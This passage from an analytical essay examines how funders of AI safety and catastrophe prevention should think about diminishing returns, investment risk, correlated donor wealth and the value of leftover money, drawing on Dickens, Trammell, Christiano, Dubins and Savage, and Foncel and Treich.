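Marginal value is proportional to E^(−1/α), so R is constant at 1/α. If α is 2, doubling the standard leaves a quarter as much room for funding, and R is 0.5. If α is 1, doubling the standard leaves half as much room, and utility is logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's field of equally valuable problems spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

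This result is easy to confuse with the earlier one for a Pareto-distributed cost, where R is 1 + α. An α of 0.5 gives an R of 2 when it describes opportunities and 1.5 when it describes the cost. A thicker tail, meaning a lower α, raises R for opportunities and lowers it for the cost.

The mathematics is sound, but the power law is a guess. The post lists easy mathematics first among the reasons for choosing it and offers no data on grants. A reader noticed that if R is 1 or more and nobody has spent anything yet, the power law implies that the first opportunity does infinite good. No grant can add more than 100 percentage points to the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so there must be a best opportunity at which the power law stops. The argument also requires grantmakers to recognise the better opportunities in advance. If a few grants do nearly all the good but nobody can tell which they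 will be, every grant has the same expected value, and returns are linear until there are no more grants to fund.

### Dickens's objection and the urn of ideas

In 2022, Dickens doubted that the threshold model used above should be taken seriously. He argued that, in his binary sketch of it, alignment research is valuable only if the total that others will do is likely to be very close to the amount required. The model's advice therefore depends heavily on forecasts of how much research the problem needs and when transformative AI will arrive. He also thought the model conflicts with how people value research, since they usually believe that extra safety work matters more when less of it is being done.

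He preferred to picture research as drawing ideas from an urn. Any idea might be the one researchers need, and they try the most promising first, so each draw is worth less than the last.

The urn is also a distribution of T, the cost of success. Suppose that each idea costs $1 billion to try, that at most one of them works, and that the first four have chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. T is then $1 billion with probability 30%, $2 billion with probability 20%, and so on. The chance of success is 30% after spending $1 billion, 50% after $2 billion, 60% after $3 billion and 65% after $4 billion. Trying the best ideas first makes the density of T fall from the start, which is the condition for a concave curve. Dickens's alternative is a binary model with optimistic beliefs about the cost.

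It also assumes that one good idea is enough. If each idea independently has a 20% chance of working and the problem needs one working idea, the chance of success after one, two and three ideas is 20%, 36% and 49%, which is concave even though no idea is better than another. If the problem needs two working ideas, the chance after each of the first five ideas is 0%, 4%, 10%, 18% and 26%. The second idea adds 4 percentage points and the fifth adds 8, so in this case early research matters less than later research, contrary to the common belief that Dickens describes.

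His point about spending landing near the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a donation can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to decide the outcome. In the running example, when others spend $10 billion, another $10 million has about one chance in 3,800 of making the difference between catastrophe and success. A donor may consider that an excellent use of money when the whole future is at stake.

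The complaint about sensitivity is more serious, and it depends on how confident the forecast is. The table shows how many percentage points another $10 million adds to the chance of success, assuming others spend $10 billion and the cost is lognormal.

| Median cost | Log standard deviation 0.5 | Log standard deviation 1.5 | Log standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.000002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
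| $10 billion | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| $100 billion | 0.000002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

In the first column, moving the median by a factor of ten divides the value of the grant by about 40,000. But that column describes someone who claims to know the cost fairly well. If a new forecast could move their median tenfold, they should have been using one of the wider distributions, where the same change divides the value by 3.2 or 1.3.

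The funder's attitude to risk is less stable. With a log standard deviation of 1.5, R at $10 billion is 2 if the median cost is $1 billion and almost exactly 0 if the median is $100 billion. Dickens is right that whether the funder should be cautious may depend on a forecast nobody can check. The forecast matters much less with a log standard deviation of 3, because the curve is then close to logarithmic throughout.

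Some of this sensitivity comes from the problem itself. Whether another grant matters depends on whether the work is nearly finished or hopelessly far behind, and using the urn only replaces that guess with one about the chance that the next idea will work. Assuming a constant R also involves a forecast. Dickens's main calculations used an R of 1.5, which for a binary payoff means that each doubling of total spending removes 29% of the remaining chance of failure. He conceded that he had no strong justification for his utility functions.

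### What grantmakers report

AI safety funding has recently grown fast enough to provide a test. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists gifts totaling about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.9 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

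If we knew the value of the marginal grant at two levels of total spending, we could calculate R between them. If tripling the total makes the marginal grant a third as good, R is 1. If the grant is still two thirds as good, R is about 0.4. Grantmakers publish much vaguer information. In *The grant decision boundary*, an earlier appeal to donors, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote that extra money would buy projects of "similar or slightly lower quality". This would be true for a small fund under nearly every curve. If the field's total is $2 billion, another $5 million lowers the value of the marginal dollar by only 0.5% even when R is 2.

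Coefficient Giving tells prospective donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. Part of the reason is that other donors can support organisations that Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund, and can broaden the coalition behind the work. The figure therefore reflects who is giving as well as how much money the field already has, and does not by itself show that returns fall steeply.

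Several statements from 2026 describe a shortage of things to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says the organization receives no promising applications for most of the activities its staff would like to see. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that seeking out founders takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. If founders and grantmakers stay scarce, returns to money should diminish quickly.

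EA Funds, which replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, also considers organisations scarcer than money, but argues that small early grants create the organisations that can absorb larger sums later. If so, returns would increase over some range. The new fund's managers expect a few of its grants to produce most of the benefit, but this is evidence about R only if they can identify those grants in advance.

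A success story also cannot settle how difficult a problem is. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose the example because it went well, and the later grant reflects a funder's confidence but does not show that the chance of catastrophe fell.

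Donors to global health have a better measure of what another grant would achieve. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* puts the marginal grant available through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, at six times GiveWell's benchmark. The AI safety statements contain no comparable number, and most come from organisations that are raising money. They compare some grants with others but don't estimate how much any grant changes the probability of success. A funder could therefore accept all of them whether its R is 2 or its curve is still convex.

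## Investment risk and the money of other donors

A funder's belief about the cost of success determines how much risk it should take with unspent money. A lone funder that has half of a known cost should accept a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin. If the catastrophe will arrive before safe bonds can double in value, it should accept even a 10% chance of winning. A funder that already has the full cost should refuse every gamble, even one with a 99% chance of winning, because more money can't raise the chance of success.

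### Bold play and timid play

In a 1965 book, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the best way to gamble for a fixed sum. Their gambler can stake any part of a fortune on each bet, and wins the amount of the stake with a probability below one half. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything each time, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less (Schweinsberg 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

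Suppose a funder has $2.5 billion, needs $10 billion and has a 45% chance of winning each even-money bet. Bold play, which here means betting everything each time, requires two wins in a row and succeeds 20% of the time. Betting $100 million at a time would succeed about once in 3.5 million attempts. Each bet loses money on average, so a funder who makes many small bets will almost certainly go broke before reaching $10 billion.

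The advice reverses when the odds favour the gambler, because small bets then give a better chance of reaching the target. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers someone who has $100, wants $200 and wins each bet with probability 60%. Staking everything at once gives a 60% chance of success. Staking about a tenth of the current fortune each time raises the chance to 99.99% and takes 45 rounds on average. Staking $1 at a time makes success all but certain but takes an average of 500 rounds. Diversified investments usually earn more than cash over long periods, so a funder who is short of the threshold but has decades to wait has little reason to play boldly.

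A deadline makes larger stakes worthwhile again. Ekhad and Zeilberger find the best stake by working backwards from the last round. Let F(i, n) be the highest possible chance of reaching the goal with i dollars and n rounds left, and let q be the chance of winning a round. Then F(i, n) is the largest value, over all allowed stakes x, of

q × F(i + x, n − 1) + (1 − q) × F(i − x, n − 1).

With one or two rounds left, the gambler with $100 can do no better than stake it all. With three rounds, the best opening stake is $50 and the chance of success rises to 64.8%, because any two wins out of three are then enough. Similarly, a funder who expects the danger within a few years cannot wait for many small favourable bets to add up.

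Trustees may also limit how much the funder can put into one bet. Schweinsberg explains that staking the maximum is then not always best. Suppose a funder has $4.9 billion, needs $10 billion and can stake at most $3 billion per bet. If it stakes $3 billion and loses, it has $1.9 billion left, and three wins will bring it only to $9.8 billion. If it stakes $2.9 billion and loses, it has $2 billion left, and three wins will bring it to exactly $10 billion. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is therefore better.

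### Double or nothing when the cost is unknown

A funder who does not know the cost has to compare points on its success curve. In the running example, a funder with no money has no chance of success, so a double-or-nothing bet is worth taking when the probability of winning is above U(w)/U(2w).

| Total spending | Chance of success | Chance if doubled | Win probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
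| $0.1 billion | 0.11% | 0.46% | 24% |
| $1 billion | 6.2% | 14.2% | 44% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 67.8% | 74% |
| $100 billion | 93.8% | 97.7% | 96% |

Betting everything on a fair coin flip, double or nothing, raises the funder's chance of success if it has less than about $1.7 billion. If the funder can find fair bets at any odds, it should aim for the sum at which the chance of success per dollar is highest, which is about $2.3 billion. With $100 million, it should stake everything on a 4.3% chance of reaching that sum, which raises its chance of success from 0.11% to 0.71%. With $1 billion, the same strategy raises the chance only from 6.2% to 7.1%. Above $2.3 billion, it should refuse all fair bets.

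A household with a constant relative risk aversion (R) of 1 or more would refuse a double-or-nothing bet unless it was certain to win, because its utility falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero. A funder of prevention can lose only the chance of success it already had, which is small if it has $100 million and very large if it has $10 billion.

### How much to hold in shares

Most investment decisions are about how much of a portfolio to put into shares, and the standard tool is a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. The investor divides money between a safe asset that earns r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ, and can rebalance at any moment. Holding a share π of the portfolio in the risky asset adds π(μ − r) to expected growth. The curvature of the utility function takes away about ½Rπ²σ². The difference is greatest when

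π = (μ − r)/(Rσ²).

The economist Philip Trammell has suggested rough figures of 6% for the return on shares, 1% for safe bonds and 14% for volatility. The table also shows the result with a volatility of 20%.

| R | Share in stocks, volatility 14% | Share in stocks, volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510% | 250% |
| 1 | 255% | 125% |
| 2 | 128% | 63% |
| 4.25 | 60% | 29% |

An allocation above 100% means borrowing to buy more shares. A funder with logarithmic utility would borrow heavily on the first set of figures and modestly on the second. On Trammell's figures, the conventional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds makes sense only for someone with an R of about 4.25, which is much higher than most other evidence about people's preferences implies. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle.

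Optimistic inputs to the formula can make a funder take far too much risk. Holding twice the ideal proportion of shares cancels the benefit of owning them, because the penalty for risk grows with the square of π. If R is 2 and the funder holds 128% in shares because it believes volatility is 14%, when volatility is actually 20%, the funder is slightly worse off than if it had held only bonds.

Michael Dickens had a similar problem with his inputs in 2020, when he applied the formula to a stock-picking strategy and got eight times leverage, which he did not recommend. A commenter pointed out that the fund he had in mind had lost 20% over three years in which his assumptions implied a 27% gain. Dickens replied that value investing often goes through long bad periods. He later conceded that he had estimated volatility from too short a sample, and that higher volatility lowers the best amount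 of leverage.

Merton's formula also assumes that R is constant, but in the running example R rises from 1 at $10 billion to 2 at $100 billion, so the larger pot should hold about half as large a share in stocks. At $1 billion, R is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Below that, R is negative and the formula gives the worst share to hold instead of the best. In this example, the formula is useful only as a rough guide for funders with well over $1 billion.

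### A small share of a large pot

So far the funder has been alone. If other donors spend B and this donor adds w, the chance of success depends on the total, so the donor's own utility of money is V(w) = U(B + w). If B is fixed, differentiating twice gives the donor's relative risk aversion:

−wV''(w)/V'(w) = −wU''(B + w)/U'(B + w) = [w/(B + w)] × R(B + w).

The donor's curvature is the curvature of the whole pot multiplied by the donor's share of it. If the pot holds $10 billion and has an R of 1, a donor with $10 million has an R of 0.001. The curve is almost a straight line over the range this donor can affect.

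A small donor's utility may be linear in money even when success requires a known total. Suppose success costs exactly $10 billion and other donors will give between $5 billion and $15 billion, with every amount equally likely. Each $10 million the donor gives then raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The donor's utility would be strongly curved only if it knew the others' total to within about the size of its own gift.

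This is the usual argument for small donors to invest boldly, and it works for a gamble whose result doesn't depend on the other donors' fortunes. If offered a fairly large bet on an independent coin toss at slightly favourable odds, a small donor should bet nearly everything, while a lone funder on the concave part of the curve should bet much less. The most realistic case is a start-up, where founders usually have to keep much of their wealth in their own firm. Most people want to be paid well for bearing that risk, but donors who care about the total money held by all donors need much less compensation.

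### When donors' fortunes move together

The argument fails if B is not fixed, as Paul Christiano explained in 2013. People tend to give in proportion to their income, so when markets rise by 10%, donations to a charitable cause should rise by about 10% too. Investors also tend to end up with similar risks, because two people whose portfolios do not move together can both reduce their risk by swapping half of what they own. A small donor's shares therefore tend to rise and fall with the cause's funding.

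Suppose the pot has logarithmic utility and the market is equally likely to double or halve. The table gives the expected value of a small donor's dollar, where 1 is the value of a dollar if the pot stays the same size.

| Other donors' share in the market | A dollar in the market | A dollar in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.25 |

When the others hold only cash, the small donor should buy shares, because it faces the straight line of the previous argument. When they hold only shares, a dollar in the market becomes either two dollars, each worth half as much as before, or fifty cents, worth twice as much per dollar, and the donor does better with cash. The donor is indifferent when the others hold half their money in shares, which is also what the group would choose if it decided together. So if the group has chosen well, the natural policy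 for a small donor is to take about as much market risk as everyone else.

If the group has chosen badly, a small donor should try to correct it. Write π* for the ideal share of the whole pot in the market and π_B for the share that other donors hold. To bring the pot to its ideal, the donor should hold

π* + (π* − π_B) × B/w.

Suppose the ideal is 60% and the donor has 1% of the money, so that B/w is 99. If the others hold 61%, the formula gives −39%, and a donor who can't bet against the market should hold no shares. If the others hold 59%, the formula gives 159%, and the donor should borrow to buy more. A small donor who disagrees even slightly with the others about the right level of risk for the group should therefore take an extreme position.

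Christiano ended up favouring risk. He thought that logarithmic utility was a fairly cautious assumption for most causes, that shares are very attractive even on that assumption, and that other altruists probably invest as cautiously as ordinary people do. He concluded that a small donor should buy risky assets to offset the other altruists' caution. His correction rules out being small as a reason in itself to take risk, but leaves open how much risk the group should take.

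### Trammell's case for ordinary caution

Trammell took up that question in 2023, a few months after the effective altruism community lost one of its largest donors in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Many writers in that community had advised donors to put everything into shares, or to borrow and buy more. Trammell observed that endowments do not invest this way. Harvard's held about 70% shares and 30% bonds until the late 1990s, and large American foundations seemed to him to take only slightly more risk than universities. He argued that the foundations might be right to invest this cautiously.

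Trammell takes his first premise from Christiano. If a billionaire who wants 60% of their money in shares divides it among 1,000 managers, each manager should hold 60% in shares, and none should hold more on the grounds that one manager's results hardly affect the total. Trammell adds that start-ups carry market risk as well as risks specific to each company, because they usually rise and fall with the stock market, but more sharply. If some donors found companies, the others should hold more bonds to offset the extra market risk in the donors' combined portfolio.

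Commenters replied that a philanthropist's problems are less tied to the stock market than an ordinary investor's. Malaria, for example, is not much worse in a year when American shares fall. Some research also supports them, finding little or no positive relation between a country's economic growth and the returns on its shares. Trammell answered that if the stock market did disastrously over 30 years, the world would almost certainly be poorer too. Peter Favaloro, who worked on these issues at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), accepted the long-run link but thought it applied to a minority of the money, because an endowment that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year would spend about three quarters of its present assets within 20 years.

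The reply is much stronger for global health than for preventing a catastrophe through research. Governments and poor households supply a large part of the resources that fight malaria, and their spending does not closely follow share prices from year to year. If a few investors supply most of the money for research, the other investors' wealth enters B directly, and the reply depends on whether their assets rise and fall together.

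Trammell's second premise is that ordinary people's risk aversion is a reasonable starting point for a philanthropist. Published estimates of R for individuals are mostly above 1, and a donor who supports a group of identical poor households should choose the portfolio those households would choose for themselves. Trammell calls this argument very weak and offers it only as something to adjust from. One commenter objected that donors can always find another household to help, so the value of extra money falls more slowly for them. For a funder with a binary payoff, the analogy with households is almost no evidence for or against risk aversion, because the curvature of the funder's utility comes from the likely cost of success.

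He also rejected the usual reasons for starting from an R of 1. One is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Under certain assumptions, an investor who follows it will very probably end up richer in the long run than one who follows any other rule. But a funder who cares a great deal about the unlikely cases in which the rule does worse may get less expected utility by following it. The economist Paul Samuelson made this point repeatedly, including in a 1979 paper.

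Christiano had offered a different reason, that influence over the long-term future depends on the fraction of the world's wealth one controls. If influence is proportional to this fraction, a donor should act roughly as if utility were logarithmic. Trammell doubted that influence is proportional, because people can bargain. Someone with a fifth of the world's resources might trade them for the changes they want most, and so get more than a fifth of the value of controlling everything. Further wealth would then bring less valuable bargains.

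For catastrophic risk, Trammell offered a simple model in which each unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining danger. This is the exponential case described earlier, where R starts at zero and rises in proportion to spending. If each billion removes 10% of the remaining risk, R is about 0.1 at $1 billion, 1 at $9.5 billion and 2 at $19 billion. A commenter called the model arbitrary and said that not knowing the curvature was no reason to suppose it might be anything. That criticism is fair for these numbers, but the model does show that a plausible way of reducing risk can lead to either boldness or caution, depending on total spending.

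The best measurement in the dispute came from global health, where Open Philanthropy had estimated an R of about 0.38 for the charities that GiveWell recommends. At that value, 10% more spending lowers the value of the marginal dollar by 3.8%. Trammell objected that this estimate holds other people's spending fixed, and that the relevant R is higher if their money shrinks when markets fall. Favaloro doubted that this adjustment could raise R from 0.38 to above 1. He pointed out that the marginal dollar loses value more slowly for a funder who can move from one region or programme to the next than it does within any single programme.

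Trammell agreed that variety of this kind was a strong reason to take risk, and told Favaloro he now thought it more important than he had at first. In one of his models, it halves R. It is a weaker reason for someone concerned with one catastrophe, because the success curve already assumes that the money goes to the best available projects, and counting the variety again would make the curve too flat. Only the ability to switch to another cause would flatten it further.

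The last major premise concerns future donations. Financial advisers often tell young people to hold mostly shares, since their future wages resemble a large, safe bond. Dickens had applied the same reasoning to a growing philanthropic community. Trammell thought the community's future donations were more like a risky share, because causes go out of fashion and much of the money comes from technology founders.

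Whether future gifts rise and fall with the market can decide the fund's whole portfolio. Suppose a fund has $1 billion now, expects $4 billion from future donors and wants 60% of the combined $5 billion in shares. If the future gifts are as safe as a bond, the fund needs $3 billion of shares and should borrow $2 billion to buy them. If the gifts rise and fall with the market, the community already has $4 billion at risk when it wanted only $3 billion, and the fund should hold no shares. The danger of a catastrophe does not fall when donors lose interest in it, so money to prevent one would still matter if the community turned out to be a passing fad. A commenter suggested that the community's money would have mattered less in that case, which might be true of some other causes.

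Trammell concluded, with wide uncertainty, that philanthropists should take only slightly more risk than individuals do. One commenter weighed the same considerations differently and thought they supported taking more risk. Neither result carries over directly to a binary catastrophe. Trammell argues persuasively that donors share each other's market risk and that future gifts are not a safe asset, but his support for an R above 1 is much weaker. If total spending is well below the median cost in the running example, R is below 1 and the group should take more risk than most investors, even after allowing for all the correlations.

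### Bankman-Fried's near-linear utility

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, planned to give away most of his fortune. In a series of Twitter posts in December 2020, he considered a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion would have someone with $100,000 bet about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would bet more like $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. He thought additional money would keep doing good through charity long after it had stopped being useful for buying things.

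Someone with linear utility would have bet the whole $100,000. A bet of half corresponds to a constant R of about 0.76, which is nearer to logarithmic utility than to linear, so his example was less extreme than he described it.

Near-linear utility would have been reasonable for a small donor whose fortune was independent of other donors' fortunes. Bankman-Fried, however, was one of the largest donors to the causes he supported. Forbes put his wealth at more than $20 billion in 2021, and most of it depended on the cryptocurrency market. Trammell noted that in the year FTX failed, cryptocurrencies also crashed, stock markets fell, and Meta and Asana, the companies behind another major donor's fortune, lost most of their value. The community therefore lost a great deal of money at a time when each remaining dollar had become more valuable.

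The mistake is large for a funder with enough money to affect the whole outcome. In the running example, a lone funder with $20 billion has a 68% chance of success and would need an 82% chance of winning to accept a double-or-nothing bet. With a 51% chance of winning, the bet would increase the funder's expected money but cut the chance of success to 42%.

In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep playing. His answer was about the value of worlds, and someone who thinks two good worlds are exactly twice as valuable as one can still have a sharply curved utility of money, if the second $20 billion does less to save a world than the first.

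In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, after hearing that billions of dollars of customers' deposits had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. He later received a 25-year sentence. The shape of a donor's utility function does not explain this crime. Someone with linear utility could have taken enormous risks honestly and gone bankrupt, while someone very cautious about charity might still have stolen to hide a loss. A utility function describes what the donor's own money can achieve, and does not entitle the donor to spend customers' money.

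Trammell thought that confused ideas about philanthropy and risk partly explained Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble. Bankman-Fried's public statements are consistent with that, but they cannot show how much those ideas contributed. Insolvency gives a firm's owners a separate motive to gamble. If the company will fail anyway, they face the kind of step in utility that Dubins and Savage studied, and may prefer a bad bet to none, whatever they think about charity.

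### Who holds the money for AI safety

AI safety also depends heavily on one donor. The earlier totals from Manifund and Coefficient Giving imply that Coefficient Giving provided about 62% of the field's money in 2025 and will provide at least 53% of the $1.9 billion expected in 2026. These shares are rough, because double counting in Manifund's total understates them, and Coefficient Giving's commitments may cover several years or activities that Manifund classifies differently. Coefficient Giving's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana.

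The table applies the two formulas to donors of different sizes, with the $1.9 billion as the whole pot. It assumes the pot has an R of 1 and, purely for illustration, an ideal share of 60% in the market.

| Donor's money | Share of the pot | R if other donors' money is fixed | Ideal holding if others have 50% in shares | Ideal holding if others have 70% in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 53% | 0.53 | 69% | 51% |
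| $100 million | 5.3% | 0.053 | 240% | None |
| $5 million | 0.26% | 0.0026 | As much as it can borrow to buy | None |

The largest funder nearly determines the risk of the whole field, so it should invest roughly as all donors' combined money should be invested, with small adjustments for the other donors. A donor with $5 million has almost no curvature in its own utility, but that alone does not justify buying shares. It should first consider how much market risk the large donors are already taking. If many small donors respond to this at once, they may overshoot. Trammell said he knew of no thorough analysis of the game between donors who have different attitudes to risk and adjust to one another.

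Annual giving only approximates the relevant sum, which is everything that people will spend on the problem before the outcome is settled. AI companies and governments also pay for safety research. If they spent another $2 billion of the same kind, the largest funder's share would fall from 53% to 26%. Much of the companies' money would still depend on how well the technology industry does, so including it would increase B without making B more reliable.

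When one fortune supplies half the money for a problem, a fall in the few companies behind it is a loss for everyone working on that problem, whereas one bankruptcy would hardly affect the total if thousands of donors each owned a different company. A small donor therefore has reason to avoid those few companies' shares, even if it keeps as large a share of its money in the stock market as the largest funder does.

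## What money is worth after catastrophe is avoided

In the analysis so far, the funder puts all its money into prevention because it has no other use for it. Most funders could also use money left over after the danger has passed, for instance to fight disease or relieve poverty. Money saved for these uses does no good if the catastrophe happens. Each dollar spent on prevention therefore makes a good future more likely but leaves less to spend in it.

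Suppose a funder with W spends x on prevention and keeps W − x. Write p(x) for the probability of success and v(W − x) for the value of a good future in which the funder has that much left, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0. The funder maximises

p(x) × v(W − x).

One more dollar of prevention adds p'(x) × v(W − x), because the good future becomes more likely. It also takes away p(x) × v'(W − x), because the good future, if it comes, will contain one dollar less. At the best level of spending the two are equal, and dividing both by p × v gives

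p'(x)/p(x) = v'(W − x)/v(W − x).

The left side is the proportion by which another dollar raises the chance of success. The right side is the proportion of the good future's value lost when the funder has one dollar less to spend in it. If another $50 million would raise the chance of success from 40% to 40.4%, a relative increase of 1%, the funder should spend it unless having $50 million less would reduce the good future's value by more than 1%.

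### Fear of ruin

Economists call the inverse of the right-hand side, v/v', the fear of ruin. It measures a person's reluctance to risk a whole fortune for a small gain. *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) introduced it in a model of a democracy where citizens vote on taxes, but each has a basic right that stops the majority from seizing income at will.

Foncel and Treich (2005), in *Fear of Ruin*, explain the ratio v/v', called the fear of ruin, through insurance. Here v is the utility of a person's wealth and v' is its marginal utility. Someone who faces a small probability q of losing everything would pay at most about q × v/v' to remove the risk. If the person has $5 billion and linear utility, the fear of ruin is $5 billion, and removing a 0.1% risk is worth $5 million. If the utility of m billion dollars is instead ln(1 + m), the fear of ruin is $10.8 billion, and removing the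 same risk is worth about $11 million.

For anyone with concave utility, the fear of ruin rises with wealth because a richer person has more to lose and is less affected by each dollar spent to reduce the risk. As a funder spends more on prevention, it has less money left, so its fear of ruin falls. Meanwhile, each further improvement in the chance of success usually costs more, and the funder should stop spending when that cost equals its fear of ruin.

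Bidders in a sealed-bid auction face the same trade-off, because a higher bid makes winning more likely but leaves less profit for the winner. Two rivals also face it if they can turn productive resources into weapons before fighting over what remains. Foncel and Treich show that bidders with more fear of ruin bid higher, and that a rival with more fear of ruin arms more heavily. They also prove that if one person is more risk-averse than another at every level of wealth, and both assign zero utility to ruin, the first has more fear of ruin. So the same caution that makes a funder unwilling to gamble with its endowment is a reason to spend more of it on prevention.

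### A funder with $10 billion

Suppose a funder has $10 billion, and spending x billion gives a chance of success p(x) = x/(x + 5). Then p'/p is 5/(x(x + 5)). If the value v of leftover money is proportional to the amount left, v'/v is 1/(10 − x). Setting the two equal gives x² + 10x − 50 = 0, so x = √75 − 5, or about $3.7 billion. At that point, raising the chance of success by a relative 1% costs about $63 million, which is 1% of the $6.3 billion the funder keeps.

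The table compares this funder with three others who have the same budget and face the same success curve. The last column gives the lowest probability of winning at which each funder would bet the whole $10 billion, double or nothing, before choosing how much to spend on prevention.

| Value of a good future | Spent on prevention | Kept | Chance of success | Win probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
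| W − x | $3.7 billion | $6.3 billion | 42% | 35% |
| ln(1 + W − x) | $5.1 billion | $4.9 billion | 51% | 56% |
| 10 + ln(1 + W − x) | $8.8 billion | $1.2 billion | 64% | 78% |
| The same however much is left | $10 billion | None | 67% | 83% |

Only the last funder maximises the chance of success. The first could raise its chance from 42% to 67% but prefers to keep most of its money to use if catastrophe is avoided.

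Leftover money also changes how much financial risk the funder should take. The success curve in this example is concave at every budget, so a funder that cares only about survival refuses a fair coin toss, while one that also values leftover money linearly accepts it. With the $20 billion from winning, it would have a 55% chance of success and $13.8 billion left over, and the product of the two is almost three times as large as before. A funder's utility of money therefore has the shape of its success curve only if leftover money is unimportant.

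Uncertainty about the leftover money makes prevention less attractive. Suppose the second funder has an equal chance of gaining or losing $3 billion once the danger has passed. Its spending on prevention falls from $5.1 billion to $4.6 billion, because the gamble makes the good future less valuable on average and each dollar kept for it more valuable. Foncel and Treich prove that such a risk lowers the fear of ruin of anyone who is risk-averse and whose expected value of an extra dollar rises with uncertainty.

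### The value of surviving with nothing left

The second and third funders' utility functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same slope everywhere and the same relative risk aversion (R) with respect to leftover money. The two funders would always agree when choosing between investments that pay out only after a good outcome, but one spends $5.1 billion on prevention and the other $8.8 billion.

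The constant matters because it is added only when catastrophe is avoided. Adding 10 to both outcomes would change nothing. Foncel and Treich's general formula for the fear of ruin, [u(w) − u(0)]/u'(w), shows this by subtracting the utility of the ruined state, which for the funder is the catastrophe. The second funder's utility is zero when no money is left, so this funder regards surviving with no money as no better than catastrophe. For the third, survival is worth 10 even with no money, and the whole $10 billion would add only another 2.4.

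This is still a modest valuation of the future. If the constant rises above 30, the funder spends everything, because even the last dollar does more good by raising the chance of success than it would if kept as the only dollar left. At 30, survival is worth about 12.5 times the most that the funder's money could add to it.

### The dispute over leftover capital

Dickens had to choose such a function in 2021 for a model of how quickly donors should spend money on AI safety before someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. If AGI turned out well, utility in his model was the logarithm of the donors' remaining capital.

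A commenter thought this was the wrong objective for an altruist. If friendly AGI arrives and can handle later dangers, the future would be astronomically valuable, and the donors' remaining capital might at most slightly speed up space settlement. The commenter therefore recommended maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The commenter argued that a funder following the model would accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for enough extra capital afterwards, and so would spend too little on safety.

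Dickens replied that he had no firm view of what the world would look like after AGI, and that he did not think the logarithm was obviously better than maxipok. An earlier draft of his model maximised the chance of survival, and the optimal spending in that draft was a much larger share of the budget each decade. He changed it because he worried that it made the question trivial, since donors should obviously spend a lot on safety research if money can buy nothing else. Both versions implied that donors should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner, and he thought this conclusion was stronger if it held even when money had another use.

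The commenter found it odd that a single fund could pay only for AI safety before AGI and for anything afterwards, and suggested splitting the capital into one fund for safety and another for other causes, each with its own spending rate. Dickens agreed that this setup was unrealistic but said he chose it to keep the model tractable, since he mainly wanted to know whether the expected date of AGI affects when to give.

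His defence is reasonable for that purpose, because a conclusion about the direction of an effect is more credible if it still holds under a different objective. But the commenter is right about how much to spend. If survival has a value K that does not depend on the donors' money, the right-hand side of the formula becomes v'/(K + v). As K grows, this approaches zero and the funder's choice approaches maxipok.

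Another problem with a pure logarithm is that its level depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder with $10 billion values a good future at the logarithm of its leftover money and a catastrophe at zero. It spends $4.7 billion on prevention if it counts in billions, but $8.8 billion if it counts in dollars. The amounts differ because the choice of unit sets, perhaps by accident, how much survival itself is worth. Counting in billions makes surviving with $1 billion exactly as bad as the catastrophe, and surviving with $500 million worse. Counting in dollars lowers that break-even amount to $1.

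A funder who values leftover money logarithmically never quite follows maxipok, however highly they value survival. They always keep some money, because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as the amount left approaches zero. But the amount they keep quickly becomes negligible as the value they place on survival rises. If survival is worth 1,000 and leftover money is worth the logarithm of its amount in billions of dollars, the funder keeps about $30 million of the $10 billion.

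A separate fund for other causes doesn't remove the trade-off either, because someone must still compare prevention with the other uses of money to decide how large each fund should be. It does let donors pay for other causes before AGI arrives, when their money is useful whether or not a catastrophe follows.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

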